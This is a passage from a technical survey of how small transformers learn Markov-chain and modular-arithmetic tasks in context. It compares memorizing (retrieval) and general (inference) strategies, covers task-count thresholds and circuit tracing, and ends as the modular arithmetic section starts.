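To test whether a network relied on the order of the symbols, Park and colleagues shuffled the input and measured how much the error rose. Shuffling keeps the symbol counts but scrambles the moves between symbols. If the example above becomes B B B B A A A A, bigram retrieval lowers the probability of B from 0.85 to 0.50, and bigram inference lowers it from 0.80 to 0.20. The predictions of the two unigram strategies stay the same. Park and colleagues divided the rise in error by the error of a predictor that knows only the chain's stationary distribution, and limited the score to the range from 0 to 1.

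A different test measured whether a network's predictions lean towards the training chains. They gave it a sequence from a new chain, obtained its estimated matrix $\hat{P}$, and looked for the nearest training chain. Then they drew $N$ fresh chains $R^{(1)}, \dots, R^{(N)}$ that the network had never seen and looked for the nearest of those. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\min_n D(P^{(n)}\,\|\,\hat{P})}{\min_n D(R^{(n)}\,\|\,\hat{P})}.$$

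A network whose predictions are no closer to its training chains than to fresh ones should score about 0, and one that reproduces a stored chain exactly scores 1. The fresh set is a sensible control because, in a large set, some chain will be fairly close to any prediction by chance.

Together, the two scores divide the runs into four regions, which depend on the task count and the number of training steps. In each region, the network's predictions were also closest to the matching formula's. Networks always used a unigram strategy before a bigram one. Bigram inference appeared after roughly 600 steps for very different task counts, but the return to bigram retrieval depended strongly on the task count.

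### The network as a weighted mix

Between the regions, no single formula fits well. Park and colleagues therefore described each network as a weighted mix of the four strategies and chose the weights $w_a$ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\,p_{\text{network}} - \sum_{a} w_a\, p_a \Big\|^2, \qquad w_a \ge 0, \quad \sum_a w_a = 1.$$

They fitted these weights separately at each stage of training, using sequences from the training chains. With 64 chains, unigram inference had the largest weight at first, followed by bigram inference. After about 1,000 steps, the largest weight moved slowly to bigram retrieval.

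The squared error of the fit was around 0.001 in most runs and up to about 0.005 where one strategy replaced another. Park and colleagues call this almost perfect, which is a little generous because a squared error of 0.001 spread over ten symbols is an error of about 0.01 per symbol, when the average probability is 0.1. Their controls are more persuasive. When they replaced the four strategies with four arbitrary predictors, the weights barely changed during training and no regions appeared. When they included all eight predictors in the fit, the arbitrary ones got weights near zero.

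They also used the weights to predict the error on *held-out* chains, which they had not used in the fit. The predicted curve rose and fell with the real one but was always slightly too high. A fixed mix therefore doesn't fully explain the networks' behavior, since they relied less on retrieval for new chains than for training chains. Park and colleagues suggest that retrieval develops on top of the inference solution and takes effect mainly when the input looks like a training chain. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* also reports that both modes can exist in the same network.

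A good fit to the outputs doesn't show that the network computes four predictions and adds them up. Park and colleagues looked for stored chains in the last layer's feed-forward neurons by comparing each neuron's effect on the output with rows of the transition matrices. In the network trained on four chains, the best-matching neurons came within a KL divergence of 0.09 of rows from the training chains and 0.17 of rows from unseen chains. The figures were 0.11 and 0.13 with 64 chains, and 0.17 and 0.18 with 2,048. This is clear evidence that the network stores the chains when there are four, but weak evidence when there are 64, where the return to retrieval needs explaining.

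Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, raise a further problem with comparing predictions. In a Markov chain, the best next-symbol prediction depends only on the average of the network's implicit distribution over transition matrices, and very different distributions can have the same average. They therefore let the network continue the input for a long time, count the transitions in the finished sequence, and treat the resulting matrix as one sample from that distribution. Many such continuations show the distribution's shape, which should be concentrated on the stored chains under retrieval and spread smoothly around the observed counts under inference. They trained new networks on Park and colleagues' task and again found both the change with task count and the later fading, so these two findings don't depend on comparing next-symbol predictions.

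### Why good performance on new chains fades

The fading (transience) is easiest to see in the run with 128 chains. Around step 600, the error fell sharply on both training and held-out chains. After that, it kept falling slowly on training chains but rose again on held-out chains.

Park and colleagues illustrated the change with an extreme input, the pattern 0, 1, 2 repeated over and over, which a random chain would almost never produce. While the network relied mainly on bigram inference, it continued the pattern without mistakes. Later in training, it based its predictions on a similar chain from its training set, and its accuracy fell to one in three.

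Their explanation is that training only reduces error on the training chains, where bigram retrieval has the lowest error. Inference has to estimate ten rows of ten probabilities from at most 512 symbols, whereas retrieval only has to identify one of $N$ known chains. Gibson and colleagues calculate that inference becomes comparable to retrieval only after about 10,000 symbols, about 20 times the length of Park and colleagues' sequences. So retrieval has an advantage throughout training, but the network must first store the chains accurately, which takes longer than forming an induction head.

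The same reasoning explains why fading happens only at intermediate task counts. With very few chains, the network stores them so early that bigram inference never dominates. With very many, storing them takes too long or may be impossible. A ten-symbol chain has 90 free probabilities, so 2,048 chains have about 184,000. A two-layer network with vectors of 64 numbers has on the order of 100,000 weights and could hardly store all of these probabilities with any precision.

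Results from a different task support the idea that the remaining advantage on the training data drives the fading. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied networks in which in-context learning gave way to a strategy that relies partly on stored information. When the examples in the input were matched to the query, that strategy lost its long-run advantage and in-context learning persisted. The study also found that the two strategies partly help each other during training, so describing them only as competitors may be too simple.

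Wurgaft and colleagues used the trade-off between storage and accuracy to predict how long a network takes to return to memorizing. In their model, this time grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, and it could become infinite if the memorizing and general solutions predicted almost equally well. Their experiments with balls and urns mostly matched the model, although the last two measured points strayed from the predicted curve. The model includes only one memorizing and one general solution, and they did not test it on the four strategies for Markov chains.

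### What moves the boundary

If storage decides how long inference survives, then making chains easier to store should raise the number of chains needed for bigram inference to appear. Park and colleagues changed the network and the data in several ways, and most of their results fit this:

| Change | Chains needed for bigram inference to appear |
|---|---|
| None (standard network) | 64 |
| Vectors four times as wide | 1,024 |
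| Feed-forward layers one sixteenth as wide | 32 |
| Feed-forward layers four times as wide | More than 64 |
| Learned position vectors | 256 |
| 1 or 16 attention heads | Little change |
| Two symbols instead of ten | Almost never appeared, even with 2,048 |

The wider network needed 16 times as many chains. Quadrupling the width multiplies the number of weights in the layers by about 16, so the number of chains needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the network. We would expect this if storage were the limit, but this is a single comparison that tested only powers of two for the number of chains, so it can't establish a rule.

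Making the feed-forward layers larger or smaller moved the boundary in the expected direction each time, with the attention heads unchanged. This suggests that the networks store chains mainly in the feed-forward layers, which fits the finding about neurons in the four-chain network.

The two-symbol result is harder to interpret. Each two-symbol chain has only two free probabilities, so 2,048 of them have 4,096 in total, fewer than the 5,760 in 64 ten-symbol chains. Storing them should be easy, as Park and colleagues point out. The 2,048 random chains also cover the space of two-symbol chains densely. That space can be drawn as a square with sides of length 1, where each chain is a point and a new chain typically has a stored neighbour about 0.01 away. Retrieval therefore predicts new chains almost as well as inference does, so it makes little difference to the predictions which of the two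 a network uses.

Learned position vectors delayed both bigram strategies, and the networks used unigram retrieval for longer. Park and colleagues suspect that these vectors make it harder to form the induction head. In a related experiment, they made each token represent the latest move as well as the current symbol. A network can then count moves as easily as symbols, without looking back at the previous position. Unigram retrieval disappeared, because it was no longer simpler than bigram retrieval and still had a higher error.

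Storage may not be the only factor, because adding chains also leaves fewer sequences for each, which could favour inference too. But a shortage of data per chain can't explain the result for the wide network. Park and colleagues gave every network the same amount of computation, so the wide one trained for far fewer steps and on far fewer sequences per chain. It still favoured retrieval more than the standard network did.

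### Whether a network needs a minimum size

In these results, a smaller network needs fewer chains to learn the general rule. Lepage and colleagues appear to contradict this, because they report that a network must exceed a minimum size to learn the rule at all.

They trained two-layer networks with one attention head on chains with 30 symbols. They varied the width from 8 to 512 and the number of tasks from 1 to 10,000, and averaged five runs for each combination. They chose a Dirichlet distribution that favours sparse rows, in which a few symbols have most of the probability. With few chains, the networks memorized them, the wide ones most strongly. With many chains, wide networks formed an induction head and predicted new chains well. Networks with a width of 32 or less did neither. Their error stopped improving on both training and new chains, and their attention stayed mostly uniform.

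In both studies, extra width encourages memorizing when there are few chains. The results differ only for narrow networks trained on many chains, and the length of training may explain this. When Park and colleagues trained networks of every size for 10,000 steps, they found a minimum size too. It disappeared when they gave every size the same amount of computation, which let the smaller networks train for many more steps. The smaller networks then reached bigram inference more readily than the larger ones.

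Lepage and colleagues also trained these networks for 10,000 steps, whatever the width, so the narrow ones may just have needed longer. Their error had stopped improving, but that doesn't rule this out, because Edelman and colleagues' networks also spent most of their training on a plateau before the error suddenly dropped. Mostly uniform attention is also expected from a network that is still counting single symbols.

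Park and colleagues' result doesn't settle the matter, because their narrowest networks in the equal-computation runs had a width of 32 and only ten symbols. To form an induction head, a network has to keep the current symbol and the previous one in the same vector. If every symbol has its own direction in each role, ten symbols take up 20 dimensions, which fit in a width of 32, but 30 symbols take up 60, which don't. The 60 is not a strict minimum, since networks can make directions overlap if they lose some accuracy. Lepage and colleagues also relate the failure to the 30 symbols of their chains.

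So the two sets of results don't really conflict. A network probably needs a minimum width to learn the general rule, which depends on the number of symbols, and any extra width mostly helps it memorize. Training Lepage and colleagues' narrow networks for much longer would show whether the minimum in their experiment is a real limit or only a matter of training time, but neither study did this.

Lepage and colleagues also taught networks the general rule from a single chain. Networks trained on one chain in the usual way quickly memorized it. But when the researchers randomly relabelled the 30 symbols in every sequence, the networks predicted new chains about as well as networks that had seen a new chain every time. Relabelling turns one transition matrix into as many as $30!$ versions (about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$), far too many to store. These versions all contain the same probabilities in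 different arrangements, so a network can apparently learn the general rule from chains that are much more alike than independent random draws.

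## The circuits behind the Markov chain transition and its two thresholds

Matching a network's predictions to a formula identifies its strategy but doesn't show how the network carries it out. Gibson and colleagues repeated the experiment of Park and colleagues and traced the parts of the network behind each of the four strategies. They then interfered with individual parts during training to find out why the number of chains matters. They concluded that there are two thresholds with different causes. The first, near 94 chains, depends on whether a general circuit or a memorizing circuit forms first. The second, which they estimate at around 7,000 chains, is where the network can no longer store the chains well enough for memorizing to help.

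Gibson and colleagues used a network with two layers, each with one attention head and one feed-forward layer, and vectors of 64 numbers. The chains again had ten symbols and random rows, but the sequences were 256 symbols long, half the length that Park and colleagues used. They trained on 8 to 1,024 chains ($K$, the task count) for a million steps, about nine times as many as Park and colleagues. The same four strategies appeared, and they still appeared after every change Gibson and colleagues tried to the network and the data, except that a network with a single layer never learned either bigram strategy. All of these networks were small, so the results may not carry over to large ones.

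### Tracing a circuit one connection at a time

Each attention layer and each feed-forward layer adds its output to the vector at every position, so the input to any layer is the sum of a contribution from the original symbol and one from each earlier layer. Gibson and colleagues treated each contribution to a layer as a connection that they could cut separately. For attention, they also separated the inputs that determine where attention goes from the content it copies. This gave 23 connections in the two-layer network.

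To test a connection, Gibson and colleagues ran the network on 512 sequences and recorded the vector that the connection carried. They then reran the sequences with that vector replaced by its average over all 512, which has a typical size and direction but does not depend on the particular sequence. If the predictions barely change, the network was making little use of that connection. They measured the change in predictions with the KL divergence and kept every connection that scored above a fixed cut-off.

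Cutting connections one at a time can mislead, because if two of them carry the same information, cutting either one has little effect. Gibson and colleagues therefore also cut all the discarded connections at once, and tried adding and removing individual ones. As a result, they adjusted three of the four circuits by one or two connections. In the final versions, removing any connection made the predictions worse, and adding one hardly improved them.

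Gibson and colleagues traced the inference circuits in a network trained on 1,024 chains and the retrieval circuits in one trained on 32. With 64 or 128 chains, the small circuit for bigram retrieval reproduced the network's predictions poorly, and recovering them took many more connections. This gap matters because retrieval and inference compete most closely at these task counts. Gibson and colleagues link the extra connections to networks above the lower threshold, but 64 chains is below their estimate of that threshold.

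### What the four circuits do

| Strategy | First attention layer | First feed-forward layer | Second attention layer | Second feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | Averages all symbols so far | Turns the average into a prediction | Not needed | Not needed |
| Unigram retrieval | Averages all symbols so far | Combines the average with the current symbol | Minor role | Helps to retrieve the stored probabilities |
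| Bigram inference | Copies the previous symbol | Encodes the pair of symbols | Averages over positions that follow the current symbol | Turns the average into a prediction |
| Bigram retrieval | Copies the previous symbol | Encodes the pair of symbols | Averages over all positions | Combines the average with the current symbol and retrieves the stored probabilities |

The circuit for bigram inference is a statistical induction head that differs slightly from the hand-built version. In the hand-built version, the second layer compares the current symbol directly with the symbols that the first layer copied. In the trained networks, both the current symbol and the copied symbols pass through the first feed-forward layer before the comparison. An induction head doesn't need this step, and Gibson and colleagues suggest that the layer may clean up the copied pairs.

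The two bigram circuits start in the same way and differ mainly in the second attention layer. The attention patterns changed at the same task counts and training steps as the predictions did, so two independent measurements agree on where the model uses each strategy.

### How bigram retrieval works

Let $s_i$ be the symbol at position $i$. The first layer turns each neighbouring pair of symbols into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors, and the last feed-forward layer, written $\psi$, combines the average with the current symbol to make the prediction:

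$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{p}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi_n$ a *task vector*, because it summarizes which chain produced the input. (In linear regression, the same name refers to the numbers that define a task. Here it means a summary that the network computes from the input.)

A simple average can hold all the evidence that bigram retrieval needs. In the earlier example, two equally common stored chains switch between A and B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. For each move, let $\lambda$ be the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the 0.9 chain to its probability under the 0.5 chain. Then $\lambda$ is $\ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$ for a switch and $\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx -1.61$ for a repeat.

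The input A B A B A B B A has six switches and one repeat, so the seven numbers add up to 1.92 and their average is 0.27. The odds in favour of the 0.9 chain are $e^{1.92} \approx 6.8$ to 1, which gives it a weight of 0.87, the same as in the formula for bigram retrieval. If the last layer also has the length of the input, it can recover this weight from the average and then only has to look up how often each chain moves from A to B. A trained network may use other numbers, but the example shows why averaging is enough.

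The feed-forward layer is essential for encoding the pairs. Without it, the vector for a pair would be a sum of one part for each symbol, $u_{s_{i-1}} + v_{s_i}$, and the average would depend only on how often each symbol occurs. For example, the long sequences A B A B … and A A B B A A B B … would have the same average, because both are half As and half Bs. A feed-forward layer can give each pair its own direction. The average then depends on how often each pair occurs, so it differs between the first sequence, which contains only the pairs AB and BA, and the second, which contains all four pairs equally often.

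### Putting one sequence's task vector into another

If the last layer uses the task vector to determine which chain to apply, replacing the vector should change the chain it applies. Gibson and colleagues ran a network on one sequence, saved its task vectors, and substituted them for the task vectors in a run on a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted from the first chain's transition matrix, but still used the current symbol of the second sequence.

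In the two-chain example, suppose the second sequence comes from the 0.5 chain and ends in A. Normally the network would give B a probability of about 0.5. With a task vector from the 0.9 chain, it should give B about 0.9. The result would be the same if the saved sequence ended in B, because the current symbol reaches the last layer by another route.

The test also worked in networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, where the small traced circuit fitted poorly. It is therefore better evidence for retrieval at these task counts than the match Park and colleagues reported between neurons and stored rows, which was weak at 64 chains. The networks may use extra connections, but they still use a task vector to help choose a chain. Gibson and colleagues got a similar result when they tested unigram retrieval by replacing the output of the first attention layer.

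A task vector could identify the chain directly, or it could record how often each pair of symbols occurred, which the last layer would then use to identify the chain. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders (simple weighted sums) to read each kind of information from the task vectors. For comparison, they built one set of vectors to encode the chain's identity and another to encode the pair frequencies. The decoders never read pair frequencies better from the networks' task vectors than from the vectors built to encode identity. They did read the chain's identity better from the task vectors than from the vectors built to encode pair frequencies, but only when the task count was small enough for the network's width. The evidence therefore favours a code for chain identity at low task counts. At higher counts, neither kind of information stood out, though a linear decoder could miss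 information stored in a more complicated form.

### The lower threshold is a race

Below the lower threshold, networks go from unigram inference to unigram retrieval and then gradually to bigram retrieval, without ever forming an induction head. Above the threshold, they jump from unigram inference to bigram inference. To locate the threshold, Gibson and colleagues checked whether a network's second layer ever put more than 45% of its attention on symbols that had followed the current symbol earlier in the input. By this measure, the threshold was about 94 chains. The lowest error on held-out chains dropped sharply at the same point.

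They explain this by proposing that the two circuits develop side by side and compete for influence on the output. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorizing takes longer with more chains. More chains also make unigram retrieval less accurate, because symbol counts no longer reliably identify the right chain.

A simple formula shows why one circuit then tends to push out the other. Suppose that circuit $a$ gives the correct next symbol a probability $p_a$, circuit $b$ gives it $p_b$, and the network mixes the two with a weight $g$:

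$$p = g\,p_a + (1-g)\,p_b.$$

Training raises $g$ when $p_a$ is larger than $p_b$. The learning signal to circuit $a$ is proportional to $g$, and the signal to circuit $b$ is proportional to $1-g$. A circuit with a small early lead therefore gains influence and learns faster, while the other learns more slowly. The early leader can come to dominate even if the other circuit would have been better in the end.

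If this is right, chance should decide the outcome near the threshold. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on data from the same chains, with $K = 94$, and varied only the random seed. Some formed an induction head early, and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. There were few cases in between. A limit on storage alone would not explain this split, because all 64 networks had the same size and the same chains to store.

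They also tried to change the winner by changing the speed of each circuit:

- **Slowing the induction head.** They cut the learning signal for attention to the previous symbol to a tenth and left the network's computation unchanged. They also trained for ten times as many steps to allow for the slower learning. The threshold roughly doubled.
- **Speeding up memorizing.** They gave the last feed-forward layer a learned label for the chain that had produced each sequence, so the network no longer had to work this out. The threshold rose about tenfold.

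Slowing the induction head is the cleaner test, because it leaves the network's capacity unchanged. The labels make memorizing faster, but they also add a learned vector for every chain and remove the need to tell the chains apart. Some of the tenfold rise could therefore come from easier storage. In control runs, each change mainly affected its intended circuit, although these runs used a simpler training algorithm than the main experiments.

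Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had already studied the transition in a small transformer and found that the memorizing and generalizing circuits develop largely independently. They contrasted this with the view that a network generalizes because it runs out of room to memorize. The interventions in the Markov chain networks strongly support a race at the lower threshold.

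A race could also explain why Park and colleagues' wider network needed 16 times as many chains before bigram inference appeared. The wider network may memorize the same chains sooner, although the result looked like a sign of greater storage. Measuring how quickly networks of each width memorize would help separate the two explanations.

### The upper threshold is probably a limit on storage

Winning the race doesn't make bigram inference permanent, because the losing circuit still receives some learning signal and the network can later return to retrieval. Gibson and colleagues argue that above an upper threshold it never does, because it can't store the chains well enough:

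| Number of chains | Order of strategies during training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Unigram inference, unigram retrieval, bigram retrieval |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | Unigram inference, bigram inference, eventually bigram retrieval |
| Above about 7,000 (extrapolated) | Unigram inference, bigram inference |

On this account, the network that Park and colleagues trained on 2,048 chains may have shown no noticeable return to retrieval only because it wasn't trained for long enough. The exact threshold could differ in their set-up, though, because their longer sequences provided more context for inference.

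The upper threshold is hard to observe, since a network that hasn't yet returned to retrieval might still do so later. Gibson and colleagues therefore measured how long bigram inference lasted at different task counts. They started the clock when the induction head appeared and stopped it when the training error fell below that of the best possible bigram inference, which a network can only achieve by memorizing. This time grew roughly as

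$$\frac{1}{(K_2 - K)^{2}},$$

where the best fit put the threshold $K_2$ at about 7,000. Apart from an offset in the fit, bigram inference should last four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. At 7,000, the time becomes infinite.

For another estimate, they counted how many training chains each network had memorized. A chain counted as memorized if the network predicted it better than bigram inference did, by a small margin. They set the margin from the chance variation in networks that saw new chains in every sequence and so had nothing to memorize. Beyond about 256 chains, networks memorized only part of their training set, and the memorized fraction fell as the number of chains rose. A straight-line extrapolation of this fraction would reach zero near 5,000 chains.

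The estimates of 5,000 and 7,000 tasks agree fairly well for such different methods, but both depend on the shape of a curve beyond the data. The first uses the median of four runs at each task count. The second extrapolates twice, first from the end of training to its limit and then to higher task counts. The estimates make it plausible that a threshold exists, but they don't establish exactly where it is.

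A storage limit is plausible here, as it was for Park and colleagues' 2,048 chains, because the network has about 91,000 weights, while 7,000 chains have 630,000 free probabilities. But limited storage doesn't fully explain why the fraction of memorized chains should reach zero. A network that can store several hundred chains could presumably still do so when there are 10,000, and ignore the rest. Perhaps each chain then comes up so rarely that storing it helps too little, or perhaps the straight line is the wrong extrapolation.

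To find out which part of the network sets the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a simplified model of bigram retrieval. It receives neighbouring pairs directly, encodes them with a feed-forward network, averages the results into a task vector and decodes that vector with a second feed-forward network. It has no attention, so it can't form an induction head. They then looked for the task count at which memorizing stopped giving this model an advantage over bigram inference.

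Adding a layer to the encoder barely changed this limit. Making the task vector longer raised it roughly exponentially, up to a length of about 100. Reducing the decoder from two hidden layers to one lowered the limit about tenfold, to the order of 100 chains. Turning a task vector into the right probabilities is apparently much harder than encoding pairs.

The simplified model is better evidence about which parts matter than about the exact limit. Its standard decoder has two hidden layers, but the corresponding layer in the full transformer has only one. With one hidden layer, the simplified model's limit is far below the 7,000 chains estimated for the transformer. The full transformer must make decoding easier in some other way, possibly through its first feed-forward layer, which also feeds into the last one.

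### A task vector can also generalize

The same simplified model learned the general rule when trained on enough different chains. With very many chains and a task vector of about 100 numbers or more, its error on both training and held-out chains approached that of bigram inference.

This is possible because ten symbols form 100 ordered pairs. If the encoder gives each pair its own direction, the average contains the share of every pair in the input, which is enough for bigram inference. In the sequence A B A B A B B A, three of the seven pairs are AB and none are AA. Given that the current symbol is A, a decoder can convert these two shares into counts and add one to each. It then gives B a probability of $(3+1)/(3+2) = 4/5$, the same as the smoothed bigram formula.

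With few chains, the simplified model memorized them even when its task vector was large enough to hold all 100 shares. Capacity therefore makes the general solution possible, but the training data determine whether the model learns it. Gibson and colleagues also forced the second attention layer of a full transformer to average over all positions, which prevents an induction head from forming. All four strategies, including bigram inference, appeared again once the network's vectors had about 100 entries.

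A circuit's layout therefore doesn't show whether it memorizes. A circuit with an encoder, an average and a decoder can either retrieve a stored chain or estimate a new one from the input, depending on its weights. A researcher who finds a task vector still has to test the network on held-out tasks. In the standard networks, whose task vectors had only 64 numbers, the poor predictions for held-out chains and the decoding results both suggest that the vectors were used for retrieval.

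The induction head generalizes more efficiently because it collects only the symbols that followed the current one, so it needs ten shares instead of the 100 that describe the whole chain. A network with vectors of 64 numbers has room for ten shares, but it can't give each of the 100 pairs a separate direction.

### Why the induction head appears suddenly

The race at the lower threshold depends on how long the induction head takes to form. Gibson and colleagues studied this formation time with an unlimited supply of chains, where memorizing plays no part, and reduced the network to a model with few parameters. Because all ten symbols play the same role on average, the weight for a pair of symbols only needs to depend on whether the two are the same, so the model doesn't need a separate weight for each pair.

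The reduced model predicts the next symbol with a weighted mix of four simple predictions:

- the current symbol itself
- an average of earlier symbols from the first attention layer
- an average of earlier symbols from the second attention layer
- an average, taken by the second layer, of the first layer's averages

Two numbers control attention. The first, $\delta$, sets how strongly each position attends to the one before it, and the second, $\beta$, sets how strongly the last position attends to positions where the first layer has collected the current symbol. When both are zero, attention is uniform and the averages give the unigram prediction. The second layer's average of symbols is exactly what an induction head computes when both are very large.

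Training quickly removes the prediction that repeats the current symbol. The other three predictions then have equal weights, and the model stays near the unigram solution for a long time. To do better, the first layer must copy the previous symbol by attending to it and the second layer must look for matches, but each change seems useless without the other. If neither change helped at all on its own, the error would be flat in both directions at first, and only chance would move the model away, possibly in the wrong direction.

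Gibson and colleagues found two weak effects that tilt the error towards the induction head. For sequences of length $T$, the error near the unigram solution is approximately

$$E(\beta,\delta) \approx E_{\text{unigram}} - \frac{I \ln T}{3T}\,\beta - \frac{F}{3T}\,\delta,$$

where $I$ and $F$ are positive constants that depend on the family of chains. Increasing either $\beta$ or $\delta$ therefore reduces the error slightly from the start.

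The effect on $\delta$ arises because random chains are slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol they had two steps before. The probability of returning to a symbol after two moves, summed over all ten symbols, would be 1 if the chain's position after two moves did not depend on where it started. For random ten-symbol chains the sum is about 1.08 on average, so $F \approx 0.08$. The excess comes from symbols that happen to have a high chance of repeating. It makes the symbol just before the current one a slightly better guess for the next symbol than a plain average is, so the first layer learns to attend to it.

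The effect on $\beta$ comes from the averages in the first layer. At position $i$, each symbol so far contributes $1/i$ of the average. The average at a position right after an earlier occurrence of the current symbol therefore contains slightly more of that symbol than usual. If the second layer attends more to such positions, it picks up more of the symbols that tend to follow the current one. Position $i$ adds only about $1/i$ to this effect, but the total over the whole sequence, $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, grows like $\ln T$.

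Both numbers grow slowly and steadily at first. Once they reach about 1, attention sharpens rapidly because it depends on them exponentially, and progress in one layer makes the other more useful. The error then drops abruptly, even though the network has been moving towards the induction head from the start.

In the minimal model of Edelman and colleagues, the second layer had to start learning before the first received any signal. In the reduced model, the first layer has a weak signal of its own because its average also contributes directly to the prediction. Gibson and colleagues removed this signal by redrawing the second-to-last symbol of each sequence at random. The theory predicted that $\beta$ would still grow in proportion to training time $t$, but $\delta$ would now grow only through $\beta$, in proportion to $t^2$. Their simulations of the reduced model matched both predictions.

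### How the waiting time depends on sequence length

When the network learns only from the last prediction in each sequence, $\beta$ grows at a rate proportional to $(\ln T)/T$, so the time before the sudden drop should be proportional to $T/\ln T$. If the network learns from its predictions at every position, as transformers normally do, the time should be proportional to $T/(\ln T)^2$, because the signal is stronger at early positions.

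Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a much steeper increase in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their networks received a list of labeled items, then one of the items again, and had to give its label. They proved that, in a simplified two-layer attention network, the time for an induction head to form grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs. Doubling the number of pairs therefore multiplies the waiting time by four, whereas doubling the length from 1,024 to 2,048 symbols would multiply it by about 1.8 under $T/\ln T$ and 1.7 under $T/(\ln T)^2$.

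The two results concern different tasks. In the labelling task, only one earlier pair is useful. The first layer's average gives the matching item a weight of roughly $1/T$, and the second layer's average gives the correct label another factor of about $1/T$, so the signal for the second layer is proportional to $1/T^2$. In a ten-symbol Markov chain, the current symbol has usually occurred many times before, and every occurrence adds the same kind of contribution. Summing over many positions turns $1/T^2$ into $(\ln T)/T$.

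This difference probably explains most of the gap, but Muşat and colleagues also used squared error instead of the usual prediction error and started all weights at zero, including those for the output. Their network first learned to output the average of all the items and labels in the input, which took time proportional to the number of pairs. The second layer then learned to match items, and finally the first layer learned to connect each label with its item. In both studies, the second layer learned before the first.

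The proof of the quadratic rule makes strong assumptions. Only three numbers can change during training, all inputs must be perpendicular vectors, and the query is always about the last pair in the list. Muşat and colleagues proved that, with suitably symmetric data, training can change only 19 independent quantities in the simplified network. In their experiments, the induction head consisted of just three of these, the three used in the proof, and training only those three produced almost the same learning curve.

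Whether the predictions for Markov chains hold also depends heavily on how the network trains. Gibson and colleagues confirmed them in larger networks with learned weights when they used plain gradient descent and a separate learned bias for each distance between positions. With AdamW, a common training algorithm for transformers and the one in their main experiments, the waiting time was roughly constant when the network learned from every position. AdamW divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so a signal that is weaker in longer sequences need not slow learning.

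The predicted growth also failed to hold in networks that encoded positions by rotating the vectors, another common choice. The theory gives a plausible reason why induction heads formed suddenly in the main networks. But because those networks used both AdamW and rotated position vectors, the theory doesn't predict how long the heads took to form, so it can't be used to calculate the threshold of 94 chains.

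## How many modular arithmetic tasks a network needs before it solves new ones

Modular arithmetic examples are exact, whereas examples in linear regression and Markov chains give a network only noisy evidence about its task. The number of possible modular arithmetic tasks is also finite. He et al. trained transformers on some of these tasks and tested them on the rest. Their six-layer networks began to solve held-out tasks at about 256 training tasks. They chose the tasks and built the training batches in a special way, which affects how to interpret this number.

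### Arithmetic modulo 29

Arithmetic modulo 29 uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 28. Any larger result is replaced by its remainder after division by 29, so 20 + 15 gives 6 and 3 × 10 gives 1. Because 29 is prime, every number except 0 can be multiplied by some number in this range to give 1, as 3 can by 10. Dividing by 3 is therefore the same as multiplying by 10, and equations work much as they do in ordinary algebra.

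Each task is a rule

$$z = ax + by \bmod 29,$$

which the *task coefficients* $(a, b)$ define. There are 29 × 29 = 841 possible pairs of coefficients, and also 841 possible input pairs $(x, y)$. In the task with coefficients (3, 5), the input (2, 1) gives 11, (1, 4) gives 23, and (10, 7) gives 65, which wraps around to 7.

The network receives up to 32 examples in a row, each consisting of the numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$. It has to predict every $z$ from the numbers before it, and it is not given $a$ or $b$.

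Two examples are usually enough to find the coefficients. If (2, 1) gives 11 and (1, 4) gives 23, then $2a + b = 11$ and $a + 4b = 23$. Substituting $b = 11 - 2a$ into the second equation gives $44 - 7a = 23$, so $a = 3$ and $b = 5$. The method fails only if one input is a multiple of the other, such as (2, 1) and (4, 2), because the second example then adds no information.

Retrieval therefore has a much smaller advantage here than with Markov chains. One example usually leaves 29 of the 841 tasks possible, or about ten if the network searches only 256 stored tasks. After a second, independent example, only one task remains in either case.

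A network also can't do well on a held-out task by applying a similar stored one. Any two different tasks, even ones whose coefficients differ by only 1, agree on exactly 29 of the 841 input pairs, or one in 29, which is no better than guessing. Good scores on held-out tasks are therefore stronger evidence for inference here than with two-symbol Markov chains.

The LessWrong post *paper club he et al on modular arithmetic part i* gives a different reason for preferring modular arithmetic to linear regression, claiming that regression has no sudden transition that depends on training time or the diversity of the training data. But Raventós and colleagues found a task-count threshold in regression, which contradicts the claim about diversity, so the lack of similar tasks is a better reason.

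### Two splits and four regimes

He and colleagues split the 841 tasks and the 841 input pairs separately and held some of each out of training. If 60% of the pairs were available for training, the network saw about 505 and never saw the other 336.

They counted a network as successful on a test if it got at least 75% of the answers right after a full set of examples. This gave four regimes:

| Name in the paper | Solves new input pairs? | Solves held-out tasks? |
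|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorization | No | No |
| In-distribution generalization | Yes, on training tasks | No |
| Out-of-distribution memorization | Not on held-out tasks | Yes, on input pairs from training |
| Out-of-distribution generalization | Yes | Yes |

The first two regimes involve different kinds of memorizing. In the first, the network has memorized the answers for particular input pairs but can't extend them to other pairs. In the second, it has learned a rule for each training task and can apply it to any pair, but it can't solve tasks it wasn't trained on. The second regime corresponds to the retrieval solution in the other experiments. The regression and Markov chain experiments had no counterpart to the first regime, because their networks received fresh data throughout training.

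Although the held-out tasks are called "out-of-distribution", each one usually combines a value of $a$ and a value of $b$ that both appeared separately in training. With 256 training tasks, each value of $a$ occurs in about nine of them on average, and so does each value of $b$. A stricter test would leave out every task with a particular value of $a$.

### The change at 256 tasks

The main networks had six layers with four attention heads each and used vectors of 512 numbers. They trained for 200,000 steps with 1,024 sequences per step, about 205 million sequences in total.

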